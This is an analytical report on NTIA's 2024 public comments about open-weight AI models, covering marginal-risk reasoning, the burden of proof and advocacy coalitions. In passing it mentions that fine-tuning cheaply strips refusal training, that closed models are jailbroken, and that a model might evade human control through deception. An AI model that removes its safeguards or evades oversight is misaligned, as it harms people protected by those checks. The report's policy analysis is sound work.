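# Public comments on open-weight AI models in NTIA's 2024 inquiry

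## The government's request and the 332 comments it received

In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how the government should treat powerful AI models whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Some developers post the weights online, while others keep them private, as OpenAI did with the model behind ChatGPT, and let people use the model only through an app or a programming interface.

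NTIA received 332 comments. In its July 2024 report to President Biden, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the agency judged the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew, and supported developers' freedom to release weights in the meantime.

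NTIA also wrote that it had based the report "in large part" on the comments and its accompanying outreach, which included two public events. Assessing that claim requires knowing what the agency asked and who replied. To understand the questions and replies, readers need some idea of what a developer shares when it releases a model's weights.

### What releasing the weights does

A model of this kind produces text or images through a long calculation that combines a prompt with billions of stored numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs many examples through the model and adjusts the weights towards some objective, so that they encode what the model has learned. For a large language model, the examples are text, which developers break into trillions of small units called tokens. NTIA notes that performance also depends on other factors, including the architecture (the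 layout of the calculation) and the training procedure. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost around $100 million to train. That money went into producing its weights, and anyone who had them and the code to run them would have the model.

NTIA names three consequences of making a model's weights widely available. First, other people can change the model. They can fine-tune it by training it further on new data, such as text in a language that the original data covered poorly. Without any new data, they can also store the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantization), remove some of the weights (pruning), or merge several models into one. These changes usually take far less money and skill than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected the difference to grow.

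Customisation can also remove safeguards. Developers commonly train a model to refuse certain requests, and further training can undo this. NTIA cites an experiment on Llama 2-Chat 13B, a chat model from Meta, in which researchers removed the safety training for less than $200 while keeping the model's performance. Anyone who does this can then share the altered copy. Closed models can also be misused. Users "jailbreak" them with cleverly worded prompts, and researchers have removed protections from GPT-4 by fine-tuning it through OpenAI's own interface. But a company that runs the model itself can screen the data customers send to it, and NTIA found that this kind of defence does not work reliably once the weights are released.

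Second, after releasing the weights, the developer cannot recall them, see who is using them, or moderate what people do with them. A platform such as Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, can take a file down, but people who already have it can share it by other routes. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. However, the code-hosting company GitHub argued in its comment that most things posted publicly on the internet stay obscure, so whether weights are "widely available" depends on discovery and on sharing platforms as well as on posting.

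Third, users can run the model on their own computers or on rented ones. A hospital or a bank can therefore use it without sending confidential records to the developer, but for the same reason nobody outside can monitor the use. This is less true of large or heavily used models, which tend to rely on commercial data centres. NTIA treats that reliance as a factor in how well legal tools such as takedown requests can work. Small models don't need a data centre. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, noted in its comment that Mistral 7B could already run on a laptop or even a phone.

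Each of these consequences can be beneficial or harmful, depending on the user. Privacy protects a hospital's patients, but it also protects a forger. Cheap retraining lets people build a chatbot for a neglected language or remove a model's refusals. Two commenters could therefore agree on every technical point above and still want opposite policies because they had different users in mind.

### Openness as a matter of degree

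A developer can release a model's weights, code, training data and documentation, each to everyone, to a few people or to nobody. Under structured access, for example, it might give the weights to vetted researchers and offer the public only a web page. In a staged release, it widens access in steps, which may be weeks or years apart, so that problems can come to light before the next step. A developer may also attach a licence that forbids certain uses, though such terms are hard to enforce. Even a developer that keeps its weights private can publish a "model card" describing the model's technical details, intended uses and test results. A company may also customise an open model and sell the result as a closed product.

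The commenters nearly all agreed on this point, at least those NTIA cites. Google, the chipmaker Intel, two software and internet trade associations, the Open Technology Institute (OTI, a civil society group), the auditing firm Holistic AI and the Future of Life Institute (a group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI) all described openness as a spectrum or gradient. An individual commenter, Michael Weinberg, made the related point that the definition of "open" was still evolving. These commenters wanted different things from the government, and the idea appealed to all of them partly because accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a policy.

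It does help in practice by making people state which component they mean. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of the model, even if it withholds the training data and publishes no documentation. But several of the benefits of openness require more than the weights. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, commented that many open models come with documentation, but that the level of detail varies dramatically and affects how fully the models can be evaluated. By that reasoning, releasing only the weights carries most of the risk of openness and brings only some of the benefits.

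### Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110

NTIA's inquiry originated in Executive Order 14110 on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Section 4.6 directed the Secretary of Commerce to consult the private sector, academia, civil society and others about powerful models whose weights are widely available. The secretary was then to report to the president on the models' benefits, risks and implications, and recommend policy and regulation. The order required the secretary to act through the head of NTIA, the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information, and to consult the Secretary of State.

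The assignment fits the agency's legal role. NTIA describes itself as the executive branch agency principally responsible by law for advising the president on telecommunications and information policy. Most of its work concerns broadband and radio spectrum, but it also published a separate report on AI accountability in March 2024, around the time the comment period on model weights closed. It could advise on AI models but had no power of its own to license or ban them. Its history may have inclined it somewhat towards openness, since part of its stated mission is to keep the internet an engine of innovation and growth, and it presented its eventual advice as a continuation of long-standing federal support for wide access to digital technology.

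The order did not cover every downloadable model. It covered "dual-use foundation models", and a model falls under that term if it meets all of these conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns from patterns in the data itself, without human labels);
- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
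- it performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. The first is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The third is evading human control through deception or obfuscation. NTIA called this last danger "as-yet speculative" and set it aside in an endnote because AI agents could not yet carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently.

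Two clauses of the definition matter especially for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model and remove its safeguards, whatever the developer intended. One clause covers models that could "easily" be modified to do dangerous things. Under the other, a model qualifies even if its developer has added safeguards against such uses.

In practice, size mostly determined which models NTIA counted as dual-use foundation models. NTIA refers to Mixtral as one, yet it also states that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than sources already on the internet. These statements are hard to reconcile if the dangerous-capability condition is read strictly. The agency seems to have used the term for large general-purpose models as a class. Its glossary supports this reading, since it treats "foundation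 model" and "dual-use foundation model" as synonyms but adds that not all foundation models display dual-use capabilities.

Size is also a poor measure of a model's danger. The agency excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and listed this as a limitation of its report, because newer small models can match older large ones. One endnote cites a developer's post arguing that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was better than its Llama 2 with 70 billion. Some of the models that worried commenters most were below this threshold, including Evo, a biological model with 7 billion parameters, and Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator with about 3 billion. NTIA had invited comments on these smaller models.

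### The notice of 26 February 2024

The request for comment appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official daily journal, on 26 February (volume 89, page 14059) and gave the public 30 days, until 27 March, to respond. The copy on NTIA's website, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), is dated 21 February, so anyone who followed the agency closely had five more days. Even so, the time was short for a notice with nine numbered questions and 39 lettered sub-questions. Respondents could skip questions and raise matters that the notice had left out.

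| Question | Subject | Lettered sub-questions | Some of what they ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to define "open" and "widely available" | 4 | Whether a number of holders, such as 10,000 or 1 million entities, should mark wide availability; how long open models take to match closed ones |
| 2 | How the risks compare with those of non-public weights | 6 | Privacy, equity, threats from state and non-state actors; which risks are most severe and which most likely |
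| 3 | What benefits open weights have compared with fully closed models | 5 | Competition, research, safety, national security, human rights |
| 4 | Whether releasing other components changes the risks or benefits | 0 | |
| 5 | Technical means of managing risks and amplifying benefits | 7 | Evaluations, safeguards, secure storage, regaining control of weights already released |
| 6 | Legal and business issues | 4 | Lessons from open-source software; the effect of licences |
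| 7 | Voluntary, domestic and international mechanisms | 10 | The government's role; the duties of hosting services; whether some people should not have access |
| 8 | How to plan while the technology keeps changing | 3 | Whether the computing power used to build a model is a lasting threshold for risk |
| 9 | Anything else | 0 | |

The wording of NTIA's questions shaped the answers. Question 2 asks how the risks of open weights compare with the risks of weights that developers keep private, and a sub-question extends the comparison to "other types of software systems and information resources". The extra risk that open weights add to what closed models and existing technologies already pose is called marginal risk. NTIA later reported that commenters generally agreed with judging open models by their marginal risks and benefits. Many no doubt did, and some had argued for this approach before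 the notice appeared, but asking commenters for a comparison also tends to increase support for making one.

There is a second, smaller tilt in the Federal Register notice. Three of the sub-questions on risk begin with "What, if any", which leaves open the possibility that there are none. The main question on benefits has no such qualifier, and neither do the sub-questions about competition, safety and national security. In one, NTIA asks how wide availability "can" improve safety, which assumes that it can. The background text also gives three paragraphs to the potential benefits of open models, for small businesses, scientists, auditors and people resisting authoritarian regimes, and one to the potential harms.

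NTIA's request gave commenters who wanted strict controls plenty of places to make their case. Its paragraph on harm specifically mentions non-consensual intimate images, mass disinformation and the falling cost of fine-tuning. In Question 5, NTIA asked whether anyone can regain control of weights that have already spread, and at what cost. In Question 7, it asked what measures could "reliably prevent" access to a model's weights, and whether the government should support or restrict their availability.

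A more serious gap concerns the burden of proof. In the notice, NTIA asked for risk metrics, thresholds and procedures that governments or companies might use to decide how available a model should be. It did not ask whether a developer should have to show that a release is safe or the government should have to show that it is dangerous, or how strong the proof must be. This matters because the outcome in July rested on a finding that the evidence was insufficient. Some commenters gave their views on the burden of proof anyway, but because NTIA had not asked for them, they are harder to compare than views on, say, competition.

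### Who answered

NTIA gives the figure of 332 without a breakdown by kind of commenter. The next best evidence is in the report's endnotes, which quote comments by name and page. They cite 52 separate commenters, equal to about one in six of the comments received. This count treats a joint filing as one commenter and leaves out two documents: an open letter from civil society organisations, dated 25 March 2024, and a response from a federal body, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, dated May 2024, well after the deadline. The sorting in the table below is an unofficial judgement made for this report.

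| Group | Commenters cited | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society and public policy groups | 9 | CDT; OTI; Public Knowledge; Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC); Access Now; American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) with the Center for American Progress and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights; Thorn; Partnership on AI; Abundance Institute |
| Open-source and open-research organisations | 5 | Hugging Face; GitHub; Mozilla; EleutherAI; MLCommons |
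| Developers of large models | 7 | Google; Meta; Microsoft; OpenAI; IBM; Stability AI; Databricks |
| Other companies and investors | 6 | Intel; Uber; the venture capital firm a16z; Holistic AI; Unlearn.AI; Phase 2 |
| Trade associations and sector coalitions | 11 | US Chamber of Commerce; National Association of Manufacturers; BSA; Consumer Technology Association; Computer & Communications Industry Association; Software & Information Industry Association; ACT; Engine; Connected Health Initiative; Alliance for Trust in AI; AI Healthcare Working Group |
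| Academics | 3 | Rishi Bommasani and colleagues; AI Policy and Governance Working Group; CSET |
| Safety and security groups | 7 | Future of Life Institute; Center for AI Policy; Transformative Futures Institute; The Future Society; RAND; Center for a New American Security; Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security |
| Individuals under their own names | 4 | Anthony Barrett; G.S. Hans; Michael Weinberg; Caleb Withers |

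Several of these organizations could be grouped differently. CSET is a university centre that works on security. Hugging Face is a company with a commercial interest in open models, and GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so two entries in the table come from the same corporate group. Thorn works against child sexual abuse and had little in common with the digital rights groups listed beside it.

Businesses are the largest group in this count, with companies and trade associations making up 24 of the 52, not counting Hugging Face and GitHub. In the passages NTIA quotes, the trade associations mostly favoured open models or asked the government to hold off. BSA, which represents software companies, wanted the government to consider specific policies only as any marginal risk became better understood. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the use. Manufacturers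 valued being able to examine a model independently and make sure it is fit for purpose. Engine, which represents startups, warned that new barriers to open resources would hurt small firms that cannot afford to build their own models.

The Alliance for Trust in AI was more sceptical. It said that large models remain difficult to run or modify even with the weights, and that it was unclear whether the weights alone would change much about what users could do. Unlike most of the other industry comments in the endnotes, this point weakens the case for restrictions and the case for openness equally, because the difficulty limits both misuse and the promised benefits.

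Smaller and less obvious businesses also commented. Uber praised open models for making competition fairer. Databricks, which sells data and AI software and had released an open model, went furthest. It thought that open weights should be allowed "even at the frontier level", meaning for the most capable models, and that the biggest risks lay in prohibiting them. The investor a16z warned of the systemic risk of an economy that depends on a handful of closed models, any one of which an attacker might compromise.

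The four individuals in the endnotes do not represent the general public well. Barrett wrote in technical detail about risk management and asked developers to release models in stages, publishing weights only after a period of controlled access had revealed no substantial harm. Hans analysed how companies might use the First Amendment to challenge export restrictions on weights. Withers observed that the best coding models were either among the most capable general-purpose models or derived from them, which suggests that it would be hard to restrict the general models without also restricting the specialised ones.

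The endnotes omit about 280 of the 332 comments. An agency writing a report has good reason to quote long, well-documented filings (CDT's ran to at least 40 pages), and organisations with staff produce these. The table therefore describes the commenters NTIA chose to quote. It probably understates the share of private citizens, perhaps greatly, and does not show how the unnamed commenters divided on the main question.

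The number of distinct people or opinions may also differ from 332. Under the Federal Register notice, giving a name was voluntary and the agency would generally post comments without change, so the total could include anonymous comments, duplicates and off-topic remarks. NTIA's total comes with no count or list of such comments. The total could also be an undercount, since one comment may represent many people or groups. The ACLU's comment carried the names of three organisations, and a trade association may have hundreds of members.

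Among the leading developers, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all filed comments, and NTIA quotes all four. The endnotes cite Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, only once, for a company policy on scaling up its models safely. It is unclear whether Anthropic also filed a comment, because five in six comments go unnamed. The same is true of Mistral and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. NTIA's notice had listed both among the developers whose releases prompted the inquiry, but the endnotes cite no comment from either.

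## The academics' argument from marginal risk

Before NTIA asked how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models and other technologies, a group of academics, many of them at Stanford and Princeton, had been urging policymakers to make that comparison. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023), published about two months before NTIA's notice, called marginal risk the "critical question" about open models and described the evidence on it as "quite limited".

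An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but the same information is on the internet. Two studies from early 2024 found that a language model did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. That result applies to the models of the time, and the academics expected marginal risk to change as models and defences developed.

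*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out the full argument one day after the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Some of its 25 authors then made the argument to NTIA in two comments, both dated 27 March, the deadline for responses. Bommasani and 20 others condensed the paper into a short comment, which Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published on its website (Stanford HAI, 2024). The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024) were longer and more cautious. The group's 23 signatories ranged from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, to Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face. Bommasani, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake signed both comments, and all the signatories wrote in a personal capacity.

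### Six steps and seven kinds of misuse

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how someone would carry it out, and what resources that person has.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm society faces without open models.
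3. Describe the existing defences, which may be technical (spam filters) or legal (criminal penalties).
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the answers to steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve.

The fourth step depends on the two before it. An open model that repeats information from Wikipedia adds nothing to the existing risk, and one that writes scam emails adds little if filters catch them. A model adds a good deal of risk if its output overwhelms the people responsible for stopping the harm.

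The authors then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and recorded whether it addressed each step clearly, partially or not at all.

| Kind of misuse | Evidence of marginal risk (step 4) | What else the study left out |
|---|---|---|
| Spear phishing | Absent | How well email services and operating systems already block such scams |
| Cyberattacks using malware | Absent | How common such attacks are, and who the attackers would be |
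| Disinformation | Absent | How well social media companies' existing defences work |
| Biological weapons | Absent | How someone could attempt an attack without a model; controls on raw materials and DNA synthesisers |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | How well companies' existing defences work |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Partial | Existing technical and legal defences |
| Child sexual abuse material | Clear | Nothing |

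The biological study did worst, leaving out four of the six steps, including how easily defenders could respond. The disinformation study showed that models make content cheaper to produce, but Kapoor and colleagues thought that spreading it, by running fake accounts and dodging moderators, probably costs more than writing it.

Six of the seven studies therefore fell short. The authors added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it cannot by itself show an increased risk from open models. Their own survey has a similar limit, because it covers only one study for each kind of misuse, and the one on voice cloning dates from 2019, well before the models at issue. The survey is good evidence about those seven studies but weaker evidence about the rest of the research.

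NTIA had cited the cybersecurity study, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, in its request for comment. It cited the study again in the July report, for instance to support the claim that the safeguards available to closed models do not work reliably on open ones. A study can support that claim about how the technology works without measuring added harm.

### Phishing, step by step

Spear phishing is email fraud in which the message appears to be written for one particular victim. Kapoor and colleagues chose a 2023 study by J. Hazell on using language models to run such campaigns at scale.

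Hazell clearly identified the threat as an attacker with little skill who plans the campaign and leaves the writing to a language model. The study earned partial credit on existing risk because Hazell gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate how much harm spear phishing does across society. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether cheaper emails would make a large or small difference.

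The first serious gap was in Hazell's treatment of existing defences, which mentioned a few but did little to examine how well the protections in email services and operating systems work. These protections matter because a filter can catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, and better writing helps a scammer only if poor writing was what had been stopping the scam. The gap also affected the fourth step, where Kapoor and colleagues found no analysis of how an open model would help a scammer get past those protections.

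Hazell discussed new defences, including Sec-PaLM, a Google language model for security work, and ways of governing AI models. This earned only partial credit on the fifth step because the study did not establish how robust existing defences are or whether more are needed. Hazell got no credit on the last step because the study left assumptions unexamined, including those about whether existing defences will fail and how cheap it already is to write scam emails without AI.

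This shows that one study had not measured the difference open models make to scams, not that the models are harmless in scammers' hands. A lone researcher would have trouble measuring that difference, because email companies, banks and the police probably hold much of the evidence on filters and losses.

NTIA gave the same threat more weight, writing in its July report that phishing and other social engineering may be the most significant near-term cybersecurity risk that open weights add. Its source was a January 2024 assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which concerns AI in general. NTIA's definition of marginal risk excludes risks that open and closed models create equally, so a general assessment of AI cannot show that open weights add risk.

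Kapoor and colleagues also applied all six steps to two threats themselves. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers and defenders had used automated tools for years, and when the researchers gave the same faulty code to ChatGPT and to Meta's open Llama 2, both models found the flaw. The rating depends on the assumptions that defenders will keep better access to the latest tools and that better models will not give attackers the advantage. It dates from early 2024, so anyone relying on it later has to recheck both assumptions. The researchers found considerable marginal risk in their other case, intimate imagery made without consent. The method can therefore produce findings unfavourable to open models, which partly answers the suspicion that its authors designed it to clear them.

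### NTIA's three conditions

NTIA took over the academics' definition almost unchanged and made it the basis for its policy recommendations. It did not adopt the six steps. Instead it wrote a test of its own, under which a risk or benefit counts as marginal if it meets three conditions:

- its size differs between dual-use foundation models with open weights and those without;
- it is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, including search engines and AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters;
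- it comes from future releases, over and above the models already out.

The agency considered the third condition most relevant to policies that restrict access to weights, because such policies work best on unreleased models.

The academics' method covers only the risk of deliberate misuse, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that it was not a complete guide to release decisions because it gives no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. NTIA improved on this by applying its test to benefits as well, but the agency still had no common scale on which to compare, say, cheaper medical research with more fraud.

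NTIA's version of the test also leaves out defences. NTIA does discuss them for particular dangers, noting for example that weapons require materials and laboratory equipment as well as information. But the test's three conditions compare one technology with another and do not account for the obstacles an attacker faces. A large number of scam emails would count as an added risk under the test alone, even if filters blocked them all.

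NTIA's test is harder to pass in another respect. Kapoor and colleagues let the assessor choose any baseline, even a hypothetical one, as long as the assessor stated it. NTIA required a risk to meet all three conditions together. Oddly, the condition about smaller models means that a larger model that produced abuse imagery would add no risk under NTIA's test, even though the academics had found the best evidence of added risk for such imagery, because open image generators below the size limit already produce it. CDT had proposed a comparison with smaller models in its comment, arguing that their spread would be much harder or impossible to control.

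The agency considered marginal risk partly out of fairness, to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks. It added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. That is sensible, but it is in tension with the test, under which such a model has a marginal risk of zero.

### The seventeen commenters in endnote 30

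NTIA states that commenters generally agreed with the marginal approach. It relies on endnote 30, which quotes 17 of them: the two academic groups; Meta, Microsoft, GitHub, Databricks and Holistic AI; Mozilla; CDT, OTI, Public Knowledge and the Partnership on AI; the Consumer Technology Association, BSA, the Chamber of Commerce and the AI Healthcare Working Group; and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

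The endnote does not list the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy or the other safety groups that wanted limits on open weights. OpenAI, Google, Stability AI, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, EPIC and the ACLU are also missing. Absence does not imply disagreement. Employees of Hugging Face and EleutherAI helped write the Kapoor paper, so both organisations probably accepted the idea. The absence of the safety groups matters more, because their members had the most to lose from the method. Johns Hopkins is the only security organisation on the list, and it names Kapoor and colleagues in its comment.

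Six of the 17 comments have a direct personal link to the paper, so the 17 did not all arrive at the idea separately. Two are the academic comments, and the other four are linked through co-authors from CDT, GitHub, Meta and Mozilla AI, though these co-authors too were giving their own views and not their employers'. Some of the quotations also go beyond support for a method. Databricks and GitHub concluded that the marginal risks were too small or too poorly evidenced to justify restrictions.

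NTIA appears to have misattributed one of the 17 quotations. It credits the AI Policy and Governance Working Group with a passage urging the government to "prioritize understanding of marginal risk", but those words and the three sentences after them appear in the comment from Bommasani and his co-signatories. The Working Group's published comment does not contain them, although a different version may have reached the docket. The published comment was more guarded about marginal risk. The Working Group wanted any such analysis to cover the whole range of ways to release a model, as well as uses that nobody can yet foresee. It also thought that the focus on weights could mislead, because training data, code and the manner of deployment can matter as much.

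The endnote shows that the idea had wide support among companies, trade associations and digital rights groups, but it is poor evidence that people who feared open models accepted the idea.

### A baseline that rises with each release

A common objection to marginal reasoning is that small additions accumulate. Once a model is released, it becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose a regulator would block any model that raised the chance of a successful attack by five percentage points, and ten models are released one after another, each adding two points. The regulator would block none of them, yet together they would raise the chance by twenty points. Closed models can also raise the baseline, since NTIA does not count a danger from open models if closed models pose it equally.

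When Kapoor and colleagues scored the voice-cloning study, they noted that it touched on a similar idea, "access ratchets", a term that suggests change in only one direction. But none of their six steps requires an assessor to add up the effect of successive releases.

Defenders of the method have a good answer for a single release, because nobody can withdraw weights that are already public. Blocking a new model of the same ability gives up its benefits and leaves attackers with the old one. NTIA gave this irreversibility as the reason for its third condition. Kapoor and colleagues reasoned similarly about image generators, many of which run on an ordinary laptop or phone. They thought it more practical to act against models tailored for abuse and against the images themselves. The baseline may also fall, because defences can improve between releases.

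The answer is weaker for a rule that governs a series of releases, because whoever writes the rule can affect all ten decisions in the example, and the public lives with their combined effect. Under the academics' version, an assessor may address this by comparing the tenth model with a hypothetical baseline in which none of the ten existed. NTIA ruled out that option for restrictions on weights by tying the comparison to whatever is already available. A baseline fixed at a certain date would show the accumulated effect, but a regulator who used one would sometimes block a model that changes nothing on its own.

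### The burden of proof

Most of the evidence is inconclusive, so much depends on what a government should do when it is uncertain. Bommasani and his co-signatories argued that anyone who claims open models pose unique or unprecedented risks "must show" how they differ from search engines, Wikipedia, open-source software and closed models. They wanted requirements on developers to rest on "substantial empirical evidence", except for abuse imagery, where they thought the risk was significant.

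This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but the six steps do not imply that it belongs there. A study with nothing to report at step four is equally compatible with releasing models until someone shows harm and with withholding them until someone shows safety, so the choice between these policies needs its own defence.

The academics can argue that restrictions would burden developers of open models more than other developers, because they cannot monitor or control what others do with the weights. If the law made them liable for every later use, some would stop releasing models. Defenses at other points, such as email filters for phishing, may work better. And no developer could prove that a general-purpose model is safe in all possible uses. The signatories also wanted better evidence, and asked the government to fund research on the risks and consider disclosure requirements.

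But the two possible mistakes are unequal. A developer who delays without good reason can still publish the weights later, while one who publishes them wrongly cannot take them back. Kapoor and colleagues themselves list this inability to withdraw weights among the distinctive properties of open models. They also concede that the size of the economic benefits is "largely undocumented". Yet in their comment to NTIA, Bommasani and his co-signatories treated limits on weights as a threat to significant benefits for innovation and competition. Thin evidence of harm is a reason to hesitate before restricting a model, but the evidence of benefit is also thin, which is equally a reason not to worry too much about a delay.

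The AI Policy and Governance Working Group proposed a middle course it called "precautionary friction". Policymakers would accept small delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release, and otherwise lean towards openness. The group admitted that programmes of staged or limited access can be slow and hold up useful work. The Center for AI Policy wanted a firmer rule. The second main recommendation in its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) was to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available.

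NTIA found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out, and let releases continue, which in practice is the default that Bommasani and his co-signatories had asked for. Supporters of openness differed in how they read the finding. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), published the same day as the report, praised the focus on marginal risk and acknowledged that the evidence was still uncertain. Public Knowledge went further and credited the agency with concluding that many arguments for restrictions "are not supported by concrete evidence". That is accurate but omits NTIA's finding that the evidence did not rule out restrictions either.

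Advocates soon used the idea again, when the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drafted guidelines on preventing the misuse of dual-use models. Scholars from Stanford HAI and two other Stanford centres urged the institute to ensure continued open release "absent evidence of marginal risk". The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, asked NIST to align the guidelines with the "marginal risk standard" that NTIA had adopted. Kapoor and colleagues had offered their framework as a way to find gaps in research and had warned against treating it as a complete guide to release. Calling it a standard makes it more demanding, because a regulator then has to fill those gaps before acting.

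### Evidence that comes after release

Filling these gaps in the evidence may take longer than a regulator can wait. NTIA acknowledged that most research on what open-weight models can do uses models already released, and so reveals little about future ones. It warned that unless research and monitoring improved, evidence that would justify restricting a model's weights "might arise only after" developers had released them. If the government must have evidence before it imposes restrictions, it may have to wait for a release to provide that evidence, and nobody can reverse a release.

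The agency words this slightly differently in its executive summary, where the evidence might come only after someone has "developed or released" a model with the dangerous capability. The difference matters because a developer can test a model after building it and before publishing the weights. Closed models can also give some warning. NTIA expected open models to have abilities similar to those of the leading closed models within months or years, and it suggested using assessments of the closed models as "leading indicators".

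Such tests can show what a model can do, which is only part of its marginal risk. They reveal less about how strangers will fine-tune the open version, how many will try to misuse it, and whether existing defences will hold. Some of the evidence on those questions will always come after the model is released.

The AI Policy and Governance Working Group made the most practical suggestions for getting evidence earlier. It wanted developers to be required to share information with the people who test their models, and the government to give guidance on which tests to run before a developer opens the weights, before deployment and afterwards. It also broke the idea of a threshold into four parts that regulators would have to specify: the quality of concern, how to measure it, what value is too high, and what action follows. Executive Order 14110, for example, used computing power as the quality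 and 10^26 arithmetic operations as the value. The group thought computing power alone was a poor guide, since the image generator Stable Diffusion 2 posed risks worth attention even though it took far less computing power to train than many prominent language models.

Tests before release would break the circle when they gave a clear result. Otherwise, someone would still have to decide whether the developer may publish the weights, and the burden of proof would be as disputed as before.

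## The civil society letter and the open-source organisations

On 25 March 2024, two days before the comment period closed, 23 organisations and 24 academics sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a letter defending open models, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). CDT and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, drafted it, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

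The signatories wanted policy to preserve the benefits of open models and to rest on clear evidence of marginal risk. Where a risk was well defined, they wanted the government to address it with narrow measures, such as enforcing existing law on civil rights and unfair trade. They conceded that openness may make some risks worse.

Much of the letter concerned export controls, which NTIA had no power to impose. They are run by another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, whose head, Alan Estevez, had said in December 2023 that he had a team working on large language models. The signatories warned against broad export controls on weights and asked for a public comment period if the bureau proposed any. They also wanted agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science to have a say alongside the security agencies. They copied the letter to 23 officials,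 including Estevez and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission.

The coalition was politically broad. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which litigates for digital rights, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, both signed the letter. Some signatories had a stake in the outcome. Engine and the Chamber of Progress represent companies, and Joelle Pineau, who signed as a McGill University academic, also led AI research at Meta. Other signatories included Public Knowledge, OTI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases its own models. Hugging Face, GitHub, EPIC, Access Now and the ACLU did not sign.

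Some of these groups had been in contact with NTIA before it published its request for comment. The Open Source Initiative's *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024) mentions a listening session that NTIA staff held with non-profits in February.

### Whether the history of open-source software carries over

Most of these groups reasoned from open-source software, which anyone may read, change and reuse. The joint letter and three of the separate comments cite the same Harvard Business School paper, which valued such software at more than $8 trillion. The three comments are CDT (2024), *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) and *Public Interest Comment* (Chilson and Whitehair, 2024), which was written for the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. The figure measures the value of software such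 as web servers and programming libraries, not AI models, so the argument depends on how similar the two are.

Chilson and Whitehair wanted NTIA to begin from the position that open weights have significant benefits compared with any risks. They thought open weights were similar enough to open-source software, which had shown such benefits for decades, to justify this starting point.

CDT was more careful, although it wanted much the same outcome. The open-source saying that "with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" means that somebody among thousands of readers will spot a mistake. It applies less well to models because people cannot read weights as they can source code. Testers of a model are also mostly looking for harmful behaviour, which differs from an ordinary coding error.

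CDT's third difference weakens the analogy most. When someone finds a security flaw in ordinary software, most users want the fix. But a fix to a model often suppresses an ability, such as writing malware, and malicious users who want that ability will keep the unpatched version. CDT concluded that some assumptions about openness and security may not hold for AI.

### Outside scrutiny and research

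CDT's strongest argument for open weights was that outsiders can examine them. It distinguished between black-box and white-box audits. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends prompts to a model and studies the answers. In a white-box audit, the auditor also has the weights, and can trace how the model arrives at an answer or retrain it to see what it can do. Outsiders can do only black-box audits of a closed model unless the developer gives them access to the weights.

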